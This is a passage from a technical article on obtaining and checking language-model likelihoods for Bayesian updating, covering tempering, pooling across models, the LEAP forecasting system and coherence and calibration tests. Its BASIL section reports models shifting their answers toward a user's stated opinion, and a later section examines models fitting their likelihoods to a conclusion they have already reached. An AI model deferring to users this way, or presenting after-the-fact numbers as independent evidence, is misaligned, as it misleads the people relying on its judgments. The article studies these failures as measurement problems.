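| All independent | 243 | 243 | 243 | 6.8 |

Conditioning on earlier evidence would give the correct ratio in every row if the model's judgments were perfect. Keeping one item per source is safer when copying is common and easy to recognise. Tempering needs no information about sources, so it is useful when nobody can trace the overlap.

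*Position* recommends tempering for systems that call the same tools repeatedly, along with pooling methods that allow for dependence. Murphy tried tempering on 80 forecasting questions and looked for the α that gave the best forecasts. When the prompt included only the current search result, the best value was 0.05, which makes the evidence almost irrelevant because it shrinks the largest likelihood ratio that Murphy's scores allow from 21 to 1.16. When the prompt also included a summary of earlier findings, the best value in most versions was 0.35, as one would expect if the summary helped the model discount repetition. But when the prompt included all the earlier search results in full instead of a summary, the best value was 0, which means ignoring the likelihoods and keeping the prior. The long prompts may have made the judgments worse.

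Murphy chose each α on the same questions used to score it, so these values may not suit other questions. A low α also doesn't prove that the evidence overlapped. If a model exaggerates the strength of each document or often misjudges which hypothesis it supports, shrinking the ratios improves the forecasts even without overlap.

Chen and colleagues multiplied all their log ratios by 0.5, 1 or 2 and found, by contrast, that leaving them unchanged worked best, although the differences were small. Their system had already removed duplicates, limited the ratios and given unreliable answers less weight, so there was less for tempering to correct. A user who combines several remedies should check that they don't discount the same overlap more than once.

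### How errors accumulate

A factor common to every state's likelihood cancels when the posterior is normalized, as in the server example. But errors in the likelihood ratio accumulate across items of evidence if they always favor the same state.

Suppose a model overstates the natural log of every likelihood ratio by 0.2, which makes each ratio 22% too high. On Amin's scale, giving a 6 where a 5 would be right has nearly the same effect. Over 20 items, the log errors add up to 4, so the posterior odds are too high by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. If the evidence is actually neutral and the prior is 0.1, the posterior is 0.86.

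Random errors do less harm because they partly cancel. If each log ratio is off by about 0.2 in a random direction, the typical total error over 20 items is 0.2 × √20, or about 0.9, which changes the odds by a factor of about 2.4.

Tempering reduces both kinds of error. With α = 0.35, the factor of 55 falls to about 4. But tempering shrinks the real evidence in the same proportion, so if the model is biased and the evidence is weak, the posterior will still favour the wrong hypothesis, only less confidently. Finding and removing the cause of the bias, such as a state description that favours one side, is more useful.

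### Repeated answers and several models

Asking the same question several times reduces random error, but the answers still count as one item of evidence. The user should average them before updating, preferably as log ratios. If two answers give likelihood ratios of 4 and 1/4, their log ratios correctly average to zero, because the answers favour opposite states equally. The ordinary average of the ratios is 2.125, which wrongly favours the state in the numerator.

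Chen and colleagues' system multiplies a document's log ratios by a reliability score, which is lower when the model's ten answers about the document disagree. With a score of 0.6, for instance, a log ratio of 1.735 becomes 1.04, so the ratio falls from 5.67 to 2.8. The score can't detect a consistent mistake, because a model that misreads a document the same way ten times still gets the highest score.

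Different models are less likely to share a mistake, so Amin queries five and takes the median likelihood for each state. For likelihoods of 0.2, 0.3, 0.8, 0.25 and 0.28, the median is 0.28, while the one high value raises the mean to 0.37. Replacing the five models with GPT-4o alone raised the total cost in the experiment from $562,000 to $688,000. Amin didn't report the same test for the other four models, so part of the increase may come from GPT-4o being a poor choice.

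Taking a separate median for each state causes a problem that Amin doesn't mention. A model that scores everything generously does no harm by itself, because the common factor cancels. It may not cancel when the medians for different states come from different models:

| | Likelihood under A | Likelihood under B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Model 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
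| Model 3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Median of the column | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Two of the three models favour A, but the median likelihoods have a ratio of 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, which favours B. Taking the median of the ratios avoids this. With more than two states, one can rescale each model's likelihoods so that their logarithms average zero, then take the medians.

Amin uses disagreement between models as a sign that an applicant may need a phone call. The system divides the standard deviation of the five likelihoods for each state by their mean, and flags the applicant for a possible call if the ratio exceeds 0.15 for any state. This ratio is very sensitive to small disagreements when scores are low. Four scores of 1 and one of 2 give 0.37, while four scores of 8 and one of 9 give 0.05.

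### Carrying a range of likelihoods through the update

A user can keep a range of likelihoods instead of a single one and calculate the range of posteriors it allows. Halpern and Pucella develop this approach for cases where a hypothesis doesn't determine a single likelihood. In one of their examples, Alice has a double-headed coin and a coin that lands heads with probability 0.75, while Bob has a fair coin. Someone tosses a coin belonging to one of them and gets heads. If the coin is Alice's, the likelihood of heads is either 1 or 0.75, and nobody knows which of her coins she would have supplied. With even prior odds between Alice and Bob, the posterior probability that the coin is hers is 0.67 or 0.60.

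The same method shows how much small differences in the scores affect the four-state résumé calculation. If each score could be one point too high or too low, a state's posterior is highest when its own likelihood takes its highest value and all the others take their lowest, and it is lowest in the opposite case.

| State | Original posterior | Range if each score may be off by one |
|---|---|---|
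| Clear reject | 0.39 | 0.22–0.54 |
| Phone screen | 0.38 | 0.26–0.53 |
| Interview | 0.19 | 0.13–0.29 |
| Strong hire | 0.04 | 0.02–0.06 |

The user can't tell whether "clear reject" or "phone screen" is more probable. But interviewing has a lower expected loss than rejecting throughout these ranges, so if those were the only two options, more precise scores wouldn't change the decision.

With several items, the result depends on whether the uncertain quantity stays the same from one item to the next. Suppose the coin lands heads and then tails. If it was the same coin both times, it can't be the double-headed one, and the likelihood ratio in favour of Alice is at most (0.75 × 0.25) / (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.75. If Alice could switch coins between tosses, she might have used the double-headed coin first and the other one second, so the ratio could be as high as 1.

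A biased state description resembles the single coin because it affects every item in a similar way, whereas misreadings of individual documents resemble a new choice each time. In that case, the extremes assume that every error points in the same direction, which becomes less plausible as items accumulate. With 20 items that could each be off by 0.2 in either direction, the highest possible odds are about 3,000 times the lowest. Ranges are therefore most informative when there are few items.

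### Chen and colleagues' complete system

LEAP, Chen and colleagues' forecasting system, combines most of these techniques. In their main experiments, it worked as follows:

1. A search agent collects documents for up to ten rounds, using only material dated before the question's cutoff. At most six items go on to the next stage.
2. The system sets the prior, from past data if possible.
3. A model judges each document on its own, ten times over. It also names the document's source.
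4. A program converts the answers into likelihoods and weakens those that vary between repetitions. It limits how much one item can count, and gives each item a weight between 0.05 and 1.5 according to its role.
5. The program keeps one document per source. For numerical questions with a prior based on data, it also discards any value more than four standard deviations from the prior's mean.
6. It combines the remaining likelihoods with the prior. If no documents remain, the forecast is simply the prior.

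For numerical questions, such as the example asking for Apple's highest share price on 23 January 2026, the last step is to compute the forecast as a weighted average. Each value has a weight of 1/σ², where σ is its standard deviation, so a value with half the standard deviation counts four times as much.

| Input | Value | Standard deviation | Share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior from the last seven daily highs | $250.74 | $7.52 | 57.5% |
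| Previous day's high | $250.74 | $12.54 | 20.7% |
| Recent opening price | $247.65 | $12.40 | 21.2% |
| All other items | Various | $300 or more | Under 1% |

The forecast was $250.16 with a standard deviation of $5.70, and the actual high was $249.41. The program discarded an analyst's target price of $190, which was eight standard deviations below the prior mean. The model had misclassified this long-term target as an estimate of the next day's price.

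The example also seems to count the previous day's high twice. That price is presumably one of the seven behind the prior, and it appears again as evidence. Removing the duplicate would barely move the forecast but would widen the standard deviation from $5.70 to $6.40. Grouping by source doesn't catch this, because it compares documents with one another and not with the prior.

To find out which parts of the system matter, Chen and colleagues removed three of them one at a time. They used GPT-5.4-mini and the same 60 questions as in the grouping test.

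| Version | Brier score | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.206 | 0.088 |
| Without repeated sampling | 0.222 | 0.122 |
| Without grouping by source | 0.230 | 0.158 |
| Without the prior | 0.281 | 0.213 |

The prior made the largest difference, which fits Amin's result with a flat prior. With only about four documents per question, a good prior helps a lot. Without repeated sampling, the system still did fairly well and used about half as many tokens. The order of the two smaller effects is uncertain because calibration error is noisy on 60 questions. It compares confidence with success within groups of forecasts, and each group contains only a few.

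### Measuring the effect of each item

For each item, the system reports a *leave-one-out* measure of how much the forecast would change without that item. This is the change in the leading answer's probability for a question with one correct answer, and the change in the mean for a numerical question.

In one case, the system had to identify a cathedral from a list of clues, and it gave the correct answer, St Canice's, a probability of 0.54. A document about grave slabs raised that probability by 0.249, so without it the probability would have been about 0.29. A search result about Christ Church lowered the probability by 0.248. Someone checking the forecast would know to read those two documents first.

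The measure can make important evidence look trivial when another item supports the same conclusion. Suppose two independent documents each have a likelihood ratio of 99 and the prior is 0.5. Together they raise the probability to 0.9999. Removing either lowers it only to 0.99, so each appears to contribute about 0.01, even though removing both would return it to 0.5. For numerical questions, the measure also misses changes in uncertainty, such as the effect of the repeated Apple price on the standard deviation.

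Reporting each item's log likelihood ratio alongside its leave-one-out effect solves the first problem. In the example, both documents would show a natural-log ratio of about 4.6, however much other evidence there was. If the system has grouped items by source and kept only one from each group, deleting that item removes the whole source, because the discarded copies are not restored.

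## Whether a model's likelihoods agree with its own verdicts

A user who has calculated a posterior from a model's likelihoods can also ask the model for its verdict and see whether the two agree. This check doesn't require knowing the correct answer, so it works even on questions that nobody can settle, such as whether an action was moral.

### The coherence test

The test has four steps:

1. Ask for the prior, with no evidence in the prompt.
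2. Ask for the likelihood of the evidence under each state.
3. Show the model the evidence and ask for the posterior.
4. Use the first two sets of answers to calculate the posterior that Bayes' rule requires, and compare it with the model's.

Suppose a model gives hardware faults a prior of 0.2, and gives the log line a likelihood of 0.6 under a hardware fault and 0.1 under a configuration error. As in the earlier example, Bayes' rule requires a posterior of 0.6. If the model's verdict is 0.75, its answers are *incoherent*, because they cannot all be right. Changing any one of three answers would make them consistent:

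| Answer to change | Current value | Value that would restore coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Prior for a hardware fault | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Likelihood under a configuration error | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Verdict | 0.75 | 0.60 |

The test doesn't show which of the three is wrong, or whether several are. But the likelihood under a hardware fault can't be the only mistake, because it would have to be 1.2, and a probability can't exceed 1.

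Comparing odds is usually better than comparing probabilities, because near 0 or 1 a small difference in probability can be a large difference in odds. Here the verdict has odds of 3 and the required odds are 1.5, so the verdict's odds are twice as high as they should be.

A single mismatch of this size may just be random variation. The comparison uses four numbers: the prior odds, two likelihoods and the verdict's odds. If each has an independent random error of about 0.3 in its natural logarithm, the typical gap is 0.3 × √4 = 0.6, or a factor of 1.8. Asking each question several times and averaging the logarithms helps separate this noise from a consistent mismatch.

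### Coherence and model size

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes’ Theorem?*, ran the test on token probabilities. They used models trained only to continue text, without the later training that makes a model answer questions. In one of their examples, the hypotheses are novelists. The prior is the probability that "My favourite author is" continues with "Jane Austen". The likelihood is the probability that "I prefer reading" continues with "subtle irony" once the text has named Austen as the favourite. The posterior is the probability that the text names Austen as the favourite after the remark about irony. Each number came from a separate run of the model.

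For each pair of hypotheses, they compared the log likelihood ratio with the actual change in the log odds. In a perfectly coherent model the two would be equal, so their correlation and slope across many comparisons would both be 1. The table gives the results for a small and a large model in each of five families, based on 6,460 comparisons per model. Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and their count is the usual measure of its size.

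| Family | Parameters (billions) | Correlation | Slope | Updates in the direction the likelihoods imply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 → 1.61 | 0.48 → 0.60 | 0.35 → 0.33 | 64% → 68% |
| Pythia | 0.21 → 12.0 | 0.51 → 0.68 | 0.34 → 0.40 | 64% → 74% |
| Falcon 3 | 1.67 → 10.3 | 0.59 → 0.69 | 0.30 → 0.35 | 70% → 74% |
| Llama 3 | 1.24 → 8.03 | 0.66 → 0.74 | 0.38 → 0.46 | 74% → 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.09 → 14.8 | 0.67 → 0.74 | 0.39 → 0.48 | 74% → 76% |

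Larger models were more coherent, but even the best one moved in the wrong direction about a quarter of the time. Every model also moved too little on average. With a slope of 0.48, a likelihood ratio of 6 multiplies the odds by only about 2.4. For the server, this would raise the probability of a hardware fault from 0.2 to 0.37 instead of 0.6. People also tend to move too little, and the 1968 design by Edwards, Phillips and colleagues was meant to correct this.

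The conclusion about size depends on the measure. An earlier abstract of the same paper reported the opposite result, that larger models were less coherent. That version used the average squared gap between the required and actual updates, which favors models that give uninformative answers. A model that assigns every token the same probability has a likelihood ratio of 1 for all evidence and never changes its odds, so its gap is always zero. Correlation avoids this problem, but a model that always moves exactly half as far as it should still has a perfect correlation of 1, so the slope is worth reporting as well.

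The low slopes may come from random errors in the likelihoods rather than from overly cautious verdicts. Such errors flatten the slope because the verdicts don't vary with them. Token probabilities of long or unusual phrases contain many of them, because the effects of arbitrary wording add up. This would fit with the lower slope that Imran and colleagues also found for less probable evidence.

Even a perfect predictor of text could fail this version of the test. Bayes' rule relates probabilities about one set of events, but "My favourite author is Jane Austen. I prefer reading subtle irony" and the same sentences in reverse order are different texts. People who name an author first may go on to say different things from people who start with their tastes. So a mismatch between token probabilities doesn't prove that any of them is wrong, whereas a mismatch between written answers about the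 same events shows that at least one is wrong.

These models are all old, and none had more than 15 billion parameters. The trend is encouraging, but we can't infer from it how coherent a current assistant is.

### Written probabilities and a user's opinion

In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) tested written probabilities from models trained to answer questions. The questions were about how a conversation would end, whether an action was moral and whether a custom was acceptable in a given country. For each case, they asked the model for a prior, a posterior and the likelihood of a piece of evidence if the outcome was true and if it was false. They then added that the user believed the outcome was true and asked for the posterior again, to see whether the model would defer to the user.

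The table shows the root-mean-square gap between the model's posterior and the posterior implied by its other answers. The last column shows how far the user's opinion moved the log odds towards it.

| Model | Gap without an opinion | Gap with the user's opinion | Shift in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.307 | 0.366 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.293 | 0.330 | 0.55 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.454 | 0.422 | 0.64 |
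| Phi-4 14B | 0.257 | 0.273 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.197 | 0.184 | 0.40 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.269 | 0.273 | 0.15 |

These gaps are large. A model that answered 0.5 to everything would have a gap of 0.29 if the required posteriors were spread evenly between 0 and 1. Model size mattered less than in Imran and colleagues' results. Mistral 7B was the least coherent of the six models, even though two of the others were much smaller Llama models.

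All six models moved towards the user's opinion, but this changed the gap between their verdicts and the probabilities implied by their other answers by less than 0.06 in either direction. Deferring to the user can make a verdict more coherent by accident. If a model's other answers imply 0.70 and it says 0.60, an opinion that pushes it to 0.68 closes most of the gap. Atwell and colleagues report that deference increased the error when a verdict was already too high and usually reduced it when the verdict was too low. They counted only cases in which the verdict rose, so the error had to increase when the verdict was already too high.

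The required posterior in this test also leaves out the user's opinion, although an opinion can be real evidence. A user who took part in a negotiation, for example, may know how it is going. To allow for this, the researchers attributed the same opinion to a third person. For GPT-4o-mini, a third person's opinion accounted for 0.32 of the total shift of 0.40, so most of the shift did not depend on the opinion being the user's. A complete coherence test would also elicit the probability that someone would express this opinion if the outcome were true, and if it were false.

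The wording of the request had a bigger effect than the opinion did. When the researchers asked how many times out of ten the model would call the statement true, instead of asking for a probability, the gap without an opinion rose from 0.197 to 0.420 for GPT-4o-mini and from 0.269 to 0.498 for Claude Haiku 4.5. An awkward question can make a model look incoherent, so the test should use the same format as the real task.

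### Evidence that should change nothing

Bayes' rule also makes predictions that a user can check without asking for any likelihoods. Irrelevant evidence has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should leave the probability where it was. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested this by adding different passages to questions and recording how confident the models were in their answers. The irrelevant passages were explanations that belonged to other questions. The conflicting ones contradicted the correct explanation. GPT-4o's average stated confidence was as follows:

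| Questions | No passage | Supporting | Irrelevant | Conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.925 | 0.986 | 0.861 | 0.875 |
| Trivia | 0.915 | 0.933 | 0.878 | 0.866 |
| School mathematics | 0.924 | 0.991 | 0.890 | 0.883 |

Supporting passages raised confidence, as they should, but irrelevant passages lowered it about as much as conflicting ones did. On the science questions, irrelevant explanations lowered the average odds from about 12:1 to 6:1, as if they had a likelihood ratio of 0.5 instead of 1.

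This is weaker evidence of incoherence than it seems, because the hypothesis could change between prompts. Each number is the model's confidence in whatever answer it gave, and a distracting passage can lead it to give a worse answer. With GPT-3.5, the other model in the study, irrelevant passages cut accuracy on the science questions from 67% to 53%, and confidence fell by the same amount, from 0.85 to 0.71, so the drop in confidence was justified. GPT-4o's accuracy fell only from 73% to 70%, on 200 questions, so its loss of confidence is harder to defend. A cleaner test would be to fix one answer in advance and ask the model how probable it is with and without the passage.

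Both models are now old, but the test is still useful for a likelihood system because it takes one extra prompt. The tester gives the model an irrelevant document and checks that the likelihoods are equal under every state.

### Long sequences of evidence

A model that handles one item well can still drift as items accumulate. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) measured this in three games in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*. Their main experiments used Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. In one of the games, The Chameleon, every player except one knows a secret word. Players take turns giving a one-word clue, and those who know the word try to work out who doesn't.

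To get the likelihoods, the researchers took the model that had given a clue, told it that a particular player was the chameleon, and read off the probability it then assigned to that clue. They repeated this for each player. In a simplified form of poker, they told the model that it held each possible card in turn and read off the probability of its bet. In the third game, two players repeatedly choose between actions A and B. The prompt described the two strategies that the opponent might be following, so the likelihoods came from those descriptions and not from a model.

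They then used Imran and colleagues' correlation to compare the required updates with two measures of the model's beliefs. The first came from asking the model directly. The second, which they call the model's internal beliefs, came from a simple statistical program trained to predict the hidden fact from the model's internal activity. Early in the games, the internal beliefs were more coherent than the answers, but both became less coherent as play continued. The correlation for internal beliefs fell below half its starting value by round 10 of the two-action game and by the third turn of the other two games.

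In the two-action game, Llama 3.1's internal beliefs changed by about the right amount at first and too little later. One possible cause is that the model tracks the proportion of A moves instead of their number. Suppose one strategy chooses A 70% of the time and the other 30%. Each A then has a likelihood ratio of 7/3, whether it comes in round 2 or round 15. But a single move changes the proportion much less in round 15, so a model that relied on the proportion would update less in later rounds.

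In poker and The Chameleon, the likelihoods come from the player that made the move, so they describe how that player tends to behave rather than another model's guess about it. When the updates disagree with these likelihoods, the error is more likely to be in the updates. The same can't be assumed when a user asks about log lines or résumés, because the model giving the likelihoods didn't produce the evidence.

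The clearest results on models released in 2026 come from Filbry and colleagues' version of 20 Questions. After each answer, they asked the model how compatible each candidate animal was with all the answers so far, and rescaled the results to sum to one. They compared this distribution with the posterior from multiplying the model's likelihoods for the individual answers. Without reasoning, all five models they tested, including the newer Gemma-4-31B, Gemma-4-26B and Qwen-3.6-35B, drifted far from this posterior after a few questions. By the end, each gave the correct animal at least 30 percentage points less probability than a program that applied Bayes' rule to the model's own likelihoods and chose its questions accordingly. Reasoning reduced the mismatch for the three newer models, and Gemma-4-31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

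This result is encouraging for recent models, but the test is narrower than the one for the server. An animal's compatibility with a list of answers is already close to a likelihood, and every animal on the list had the same prior. The experiment therefore shows that a reasoning model can judge ten answers together much as it judges them one by one, but it doesn't test how well the model's verdict would account for an uneven prior.

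### The order of the questions

If a model answers all the questions in one conversation, its earlier answers can influence its later ones. Vitali and Banaji (2026) tested this in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, using a puzzle that Banaji and other colleagues had already given to people. A man and a woman work at the same hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse, but the model isn't told who has which job. The model estimates the probability of each arrangement, is told that the man (or, in other trials, the woman) recently performed surgery, and then estimates the probabilities again. It also estimates the likelihoods, which are the percentage of doctors and the percentage of nurses of that person's sex who perform surgery.

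The researchers held 420 conversations with each of two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The likelihood questions came first in half of the conversations and last in the other half. In 99–100% of trials, the models said that exactly 0% of nurses perform surgery. If that is true, a person who has performed surgery can't be the nurse, so the posterior must be 1.

Claude gave a posterior of 1.00 in all 210 conversations where it had already given the likelihoods. Its median answer was 0.95 when it gave the posterior first. GPT-4o's posteriors also depended strongly on the order. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means every answer in one order is higher than every answer in the other, the effect was 0.74 for Claude, 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.33 for people. In a similar puzzle about a pilot and a flight attendant, the order affected the models but not the people.

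Rounding doesn't explain the 0.95. Suppose half of doctors and 0.5% of nurses perform surgery, and the model rounded the figure for nurses down to zero. The likelihood ratio would still be 100, and with a prior of 0.67 the posterior would be 0.995. With that prior, an answer of 0.95 implies a ratio of only about 9, so more than 5% of nurses would have to perform surgery, but the same model then put that figure at zero.

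The coherence test also casts doubt on the paper's main claim. In another experiment, a man and a woman have both performed surgery, and a fictional person says the man is more likely to be a doctor. Both models rated this statement as unfair and inaccurate. Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy, because the models had used the fact that more doctors are men. But if no nurse performs surgery, and each person must be either a doctor or a nurse, then both are certain to be doctors. Given their own likelihoods, the models were right to call the statement inaccurate.

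### Deciding which answer is wrong

When a calculated posterior disagrees with the model's verdict, the posterior may be the one that is wrong, because Bayes' rule carries over any errors in the prior and likelihoods. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, found signs that these errors are often the larger problem. (This is a different group from the one behind the LEAP forecasting system.) They compared several ways for a model to take in evidence. Some gave nearly the posterior that Bayes' rule requires, while others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. The rules of thumb often did better on the task than exact Bayesian updates.

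If the prior and likelihoods were accurate, that could happen only by luck, because no other method would do better on average than Bayes' rule. So Chen, Jörke and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is wrong. A verdict may draw on knowledge that the separate likelihoods miss, such as how two pieces of evidence overlap. Forcing it to agree with the likelihoods would then make it worse.

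Agreement doesn't prove that the answers are right either. Suppose a model swaps the server likelihoods, giving 0.1 for a hardware fault and 0.6 for a configuration error. With the prior of 0.2, Bayes' rule then gives a posterior of 0.04. A model that answers 0.04 passes the test, but the correct answer is 0.6, and only a comparison with real failures would reveal the mistake.

This matters for attempts to train models to be coherent. Atwell and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B on the verdicts that best fitted its own priors and likelihoods. Their two training methods cut the shift towards the user's opinion from 1.16 to 0.78 and 0.70. Because the training needs no correct answers, it is easier to do, but it can't correct the model's likelihoods. If those are wrong, it teaches the model to repeat the error in its verdicts.

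The written probabilities may also differ from whatever guides a model's choices. *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* examines models on diagnosis problems and gives testable conditions under which their reported probabilities can't be a rational agent's beliefs. In the two-action game, Sobotka and colleagues found that acting on the model's internal beliefs would have earned more than the model's own moves in about 95% of games. This matters less to a user who takes only the likelihoods from the model and makes the decision elsewhere.

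### Whether the likelihood is a separate judgment

A likelihood is supposed to reflect how often a state produces the evidence. But a model that reads the log line and immediately concludes that the cause is a hardware fault could choose likelihoods to suit that conclusion. The coherence test may not detect this. Suppose the prior is 0.2 and the model has jumped to a verdict of 0.9, when the correct likelihood ratio is 6 and the correct posterior is 0.6:

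| What the model does | Likelihood under a hardware fault | Likelihood under a configuration error | Posterior by Bayes' rule | Agrees with the verdict of 0.9? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives its verdict again in place of likelihoods | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.69 | No |
| Works backwards from its verdict | 0.9 | 0.025 | 0.90 | Yes |

If a model works backwards from its verdict to the likelihoods, the two agree perfectly, but the posterior is worse. The likelihoods then add no information to the verdict, and reusing them with another company's prior would carry over the original mistake.

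One way to test whether a model fits its likelihoods to its verdict is to ask for the verdict first and see whether the likelihoods change. In the hospital puzzle they could hardly have changed, since the models put the share of nurses who perform surgery at zero in nearly every trial. After answering 0.95, a model that was fitting its likelihoods to its verdict would have put that share at a few per cent, but the models still gave zero, which contradicted the verdict. The influence ran from the likelihoods to the verdict.

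That result may not extend to harder questions. A model can recall whether nurses perform surgery without reference to the man and woman in the puzzle. It is unlikely to have learned how often weak programmers write a particular kind of résumé, so its overall impression of the applicant is more likely to influence the likelihood it gives.

Asking for each quantity in a separate conversation prevents the model from copying or adjusting to its earlier answers. Imran and colleagues did this for all three quantities, so the agreement they found can't have come from copying. Filbry and colleagues found that forecasts were much less consistent across chats than within one, which suggests that some of the coherence in a single conversation depends on seeing the earlier answers. But even in separate conversations, the model can reach the same hasty conclusion each time if every likelihood prompt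 contains the log line. A stronger safeguard, as in 20 Questions, is to get the probabilities before showing the model the evidence, so that a conclusion drawn from the evidence can't influence them.

When the model has to see the evidence, a user can add something to the likelihood prompt that should affect the verdict but not the likelihood. One example is "The engineer on duty thinks it is a hardware fault", provided the engineer's opinion doesn't affect what the log contains. If the likelihood under a configuration error then falls from 0.10 to 0.05, the model's verdict is affecting its likelihood. Atwell and colleagues added opinions only to the request for a posterior, so their results don't show whether likelihoods would also have changed.

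Another check is to ask the model about the opposite evidence in a new conversation. Under a hardware fault, the probabilities that the log contains a write timeout and that it doesn't must add up to one. Suppose the model gives 0.8 for a timeout when shown a log that contains one, and 0.7 for no timeout when shown a log without one. These add up to 1.5, so at least one is too high, perhaps because the model generates reasons why a hardware fault would explain whatever log it is shown. This check doesn't use a verdict, so it can catch wrong likelihoods that pass the coherence test.

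## Testing likelihoods on cases with known answers

A model can pass every coherence test and still be wrong about how often hardware faults leave a write timeout in the log. To detect this kind of error, a user needs facts from outside the model, such as a measured likelihood or past cases whose true state is now known.

### Likelihoods that are already known

Medical and drug tests are convenient because researchers publish their error rates. The *sensitivity* of a test is the probability of a positive result for someone who has the condition, and the *specificity* is the probability of a negative result for someone who doesn't. *Balancing Evidentiary Value and Sample Size of Adaptive Designs* (2025) gives the formulas that turn these figures into likelihood ratios:

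ratio for a positive result = sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

ratio for a negative result = (1 − sensitivity) / specificity

The drug test described earlier has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90%, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.10 = 9.5. Suppose a model says that 95% of users and 2% of non-users test positive. The first answer is correct and the second is only eight percentage points too low, but together they give a ratio of 47.5, five times the correct value. A tester should therefore compare the ratios as well as the probabilities.

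The weakness of this test is that the model's training data may include the published figures. Reproducing them correctly would then be little evidence of how well the model can estimate the contents of a company's server logs.

A model cannot answer an invented problem from memory. In *An exploratory study of hybrid explanation of Bayesian network derived likelihood ratios*, Keppens gives a small example about a violent crime. The probability that the suspect had contact with the victim is 0.9 if the suspect is guilty and 0.01 if not. Contact leaves a trace with probability 0.9 if the suspect is guilty and 0.2 if not. If no trace was left, a matching one turns up by chance 2% of the time. The likelihood of a match is therefore 0.814 for a guilty suspect and 0.022 for an innocent one, a ratio of about 37. The problem can reveal that a model has confused P(e | h) with P(h | e), but it doesn't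 test knowledge of the world, because a model that receives all five figures only has to do arithmetic.

Simulated cases need to come from a source other than the model being tested. *MoBayes* (Kesmen, Elhassan and colleagues, 2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 for the probabilities of symptoms given each of 18 diseases, and then had the same model generate the patients. If a model wrongly believes that 80% of people with some disease have a fever, about 80% of the patients it invents with that disease will have one, and the test won't reveal the error. This was reasonable for the paper's purpose of comparing two uses of one model's knowledge, but it can't show whether that knowledge is correct.

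### Comparisons with real data

Large surveys contain thousands of conditional probabilities. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović et al., 2025) builds 169 tasks from ten US datasets on subjects such as health, income and crime. One task asks for the probability that a person of a given age has ever used marijuana, and the model picks a band five percentage points wide. A score of 100 means the model's answers are statistically indistinguishable from the data, and 0 means they are no better than an uninformed guess, such as giving every answer the same probability.

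The best models averaged 41 when the question specified one characteristic of the person, and 33 when it specified two to five. Giving every group the average for the whole population scored 46 on a subset of the harder tasks.

If someone uses the population average as the likelihood under every state, all the likelihood ratios are 1 and no evidence changes the probabilities of the states. So a score of 46 is compatible with knowing nothing about the ratios. Conversely, doubling every likelihood would lower the score without changing the ratios. The study shows that the models' conditional probabilities were inaccurate, but it doesn't measure the errors in their ratios. The models it tested, including GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, are also old by now. On 11 tasks where GPT-4.1 had scored 0, it scored 0 again with web search.

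Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *OpenEstimate*, made memorisation less likely by combining conditions at random. A typical question asks for the average weight of US adults who have diabetes and whose blood mercury lies in a certain range. They compared each estimate with one from a small random sample of the real data:

| Subject | o4-mini closer than a sample of 5 | o4-mini closer than a sample of 30 |
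|---|---|---|
| Health | 74% of questions | 38% |
| Company finance | 51% | 51% |
| Salaries | 37% | 9% |

Overall, a model's estimate was about as accurate as one based on five random cases. If the true proportion is 30%, an estimate from five cases is typically off by about 20 percentage points. An engineer with logs from thirty past hardware faults should usually count the cases instead of asking a model. The models' stated confidence was also only weakly related to their accuracy, so a narrow range from a model is not a good reason to trust its estimate.

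The engineer can also use both. Nafar and Venable treat the model's estimate as if it were a number of imaginary observations:

combined estimate = (α × model's estimate + number of cases with the evidence) / (α + number of cases)

Here α is the number of real cases that the model's estimate counts as. Suppose α is 10, the model gives the log line a likelihood of 0.6 under a hardware fault, and the line appears in 6 of 20 real hardware faults. The combined estimate is (10 × 0.6 + 6) / (10 + 20) = 0.4. In tests on published networks, GPT-4o's estimates combined with only three sampled cases were more accurate than either GPT-4o alone or thirty cases without the model.

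### Checking ratios on labelled cases

Counting works for a log line that recurs, but many items of evidence are long texts that appear only once. For these, we can group cases by the model's answer instead of by the evidence. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood-ratios in speaker recognition* (van Leeuwen and Brümmer, 2013) summarizes the property to check as "the LR of the LR is the LR", where LR stands for likelihood ratio. If a model's ratios are calibrated, a ratio of 10 should appear ten times as often when the hypothesis is true as when it is false.

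Suppose a company has the full logs of 200 failures that engineers traced to hardware faults and 200 that they traced to configuration errors. A model reads each log and supplies the two likelihoods, from which the company calculates a ratio in favour of a hardware fault. To keep the example short, all the ratios are close to 10, 1 or 0.1:

| Model's ratio | Hardware faults (200) | Configuration errors (200) | Observed ratio |
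|---|---|---|---|
| About 10 | 30 | 12 | 15% / 6% = 2.5 |
| About 1 | 140 | 140 | 1 |
| About 0.1 | 30 | 48 | 15% / 24% = 0.625 |

When the model gives a likelihood ratio of 10, the observed ratio is 2.5. With a prior of 0.2 for a hardware fault, a ratio of 10 gives a posterior of 0.71, while the observed ratio gives 0.38. Chance can't easily explain the gap, because with these counts the 95% confidence interval for the observed ratio runs from about 1.3 to 4.7.

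The calculation compares percentages within each column, so the two groups can differ in size, and their relative sizes don't have to reflect the prior. It requires trustworthy labels and cases that weren't in the model's training data. If that data included how a famous outage ended, the model may adjust its likelihoods to fit that outcome.

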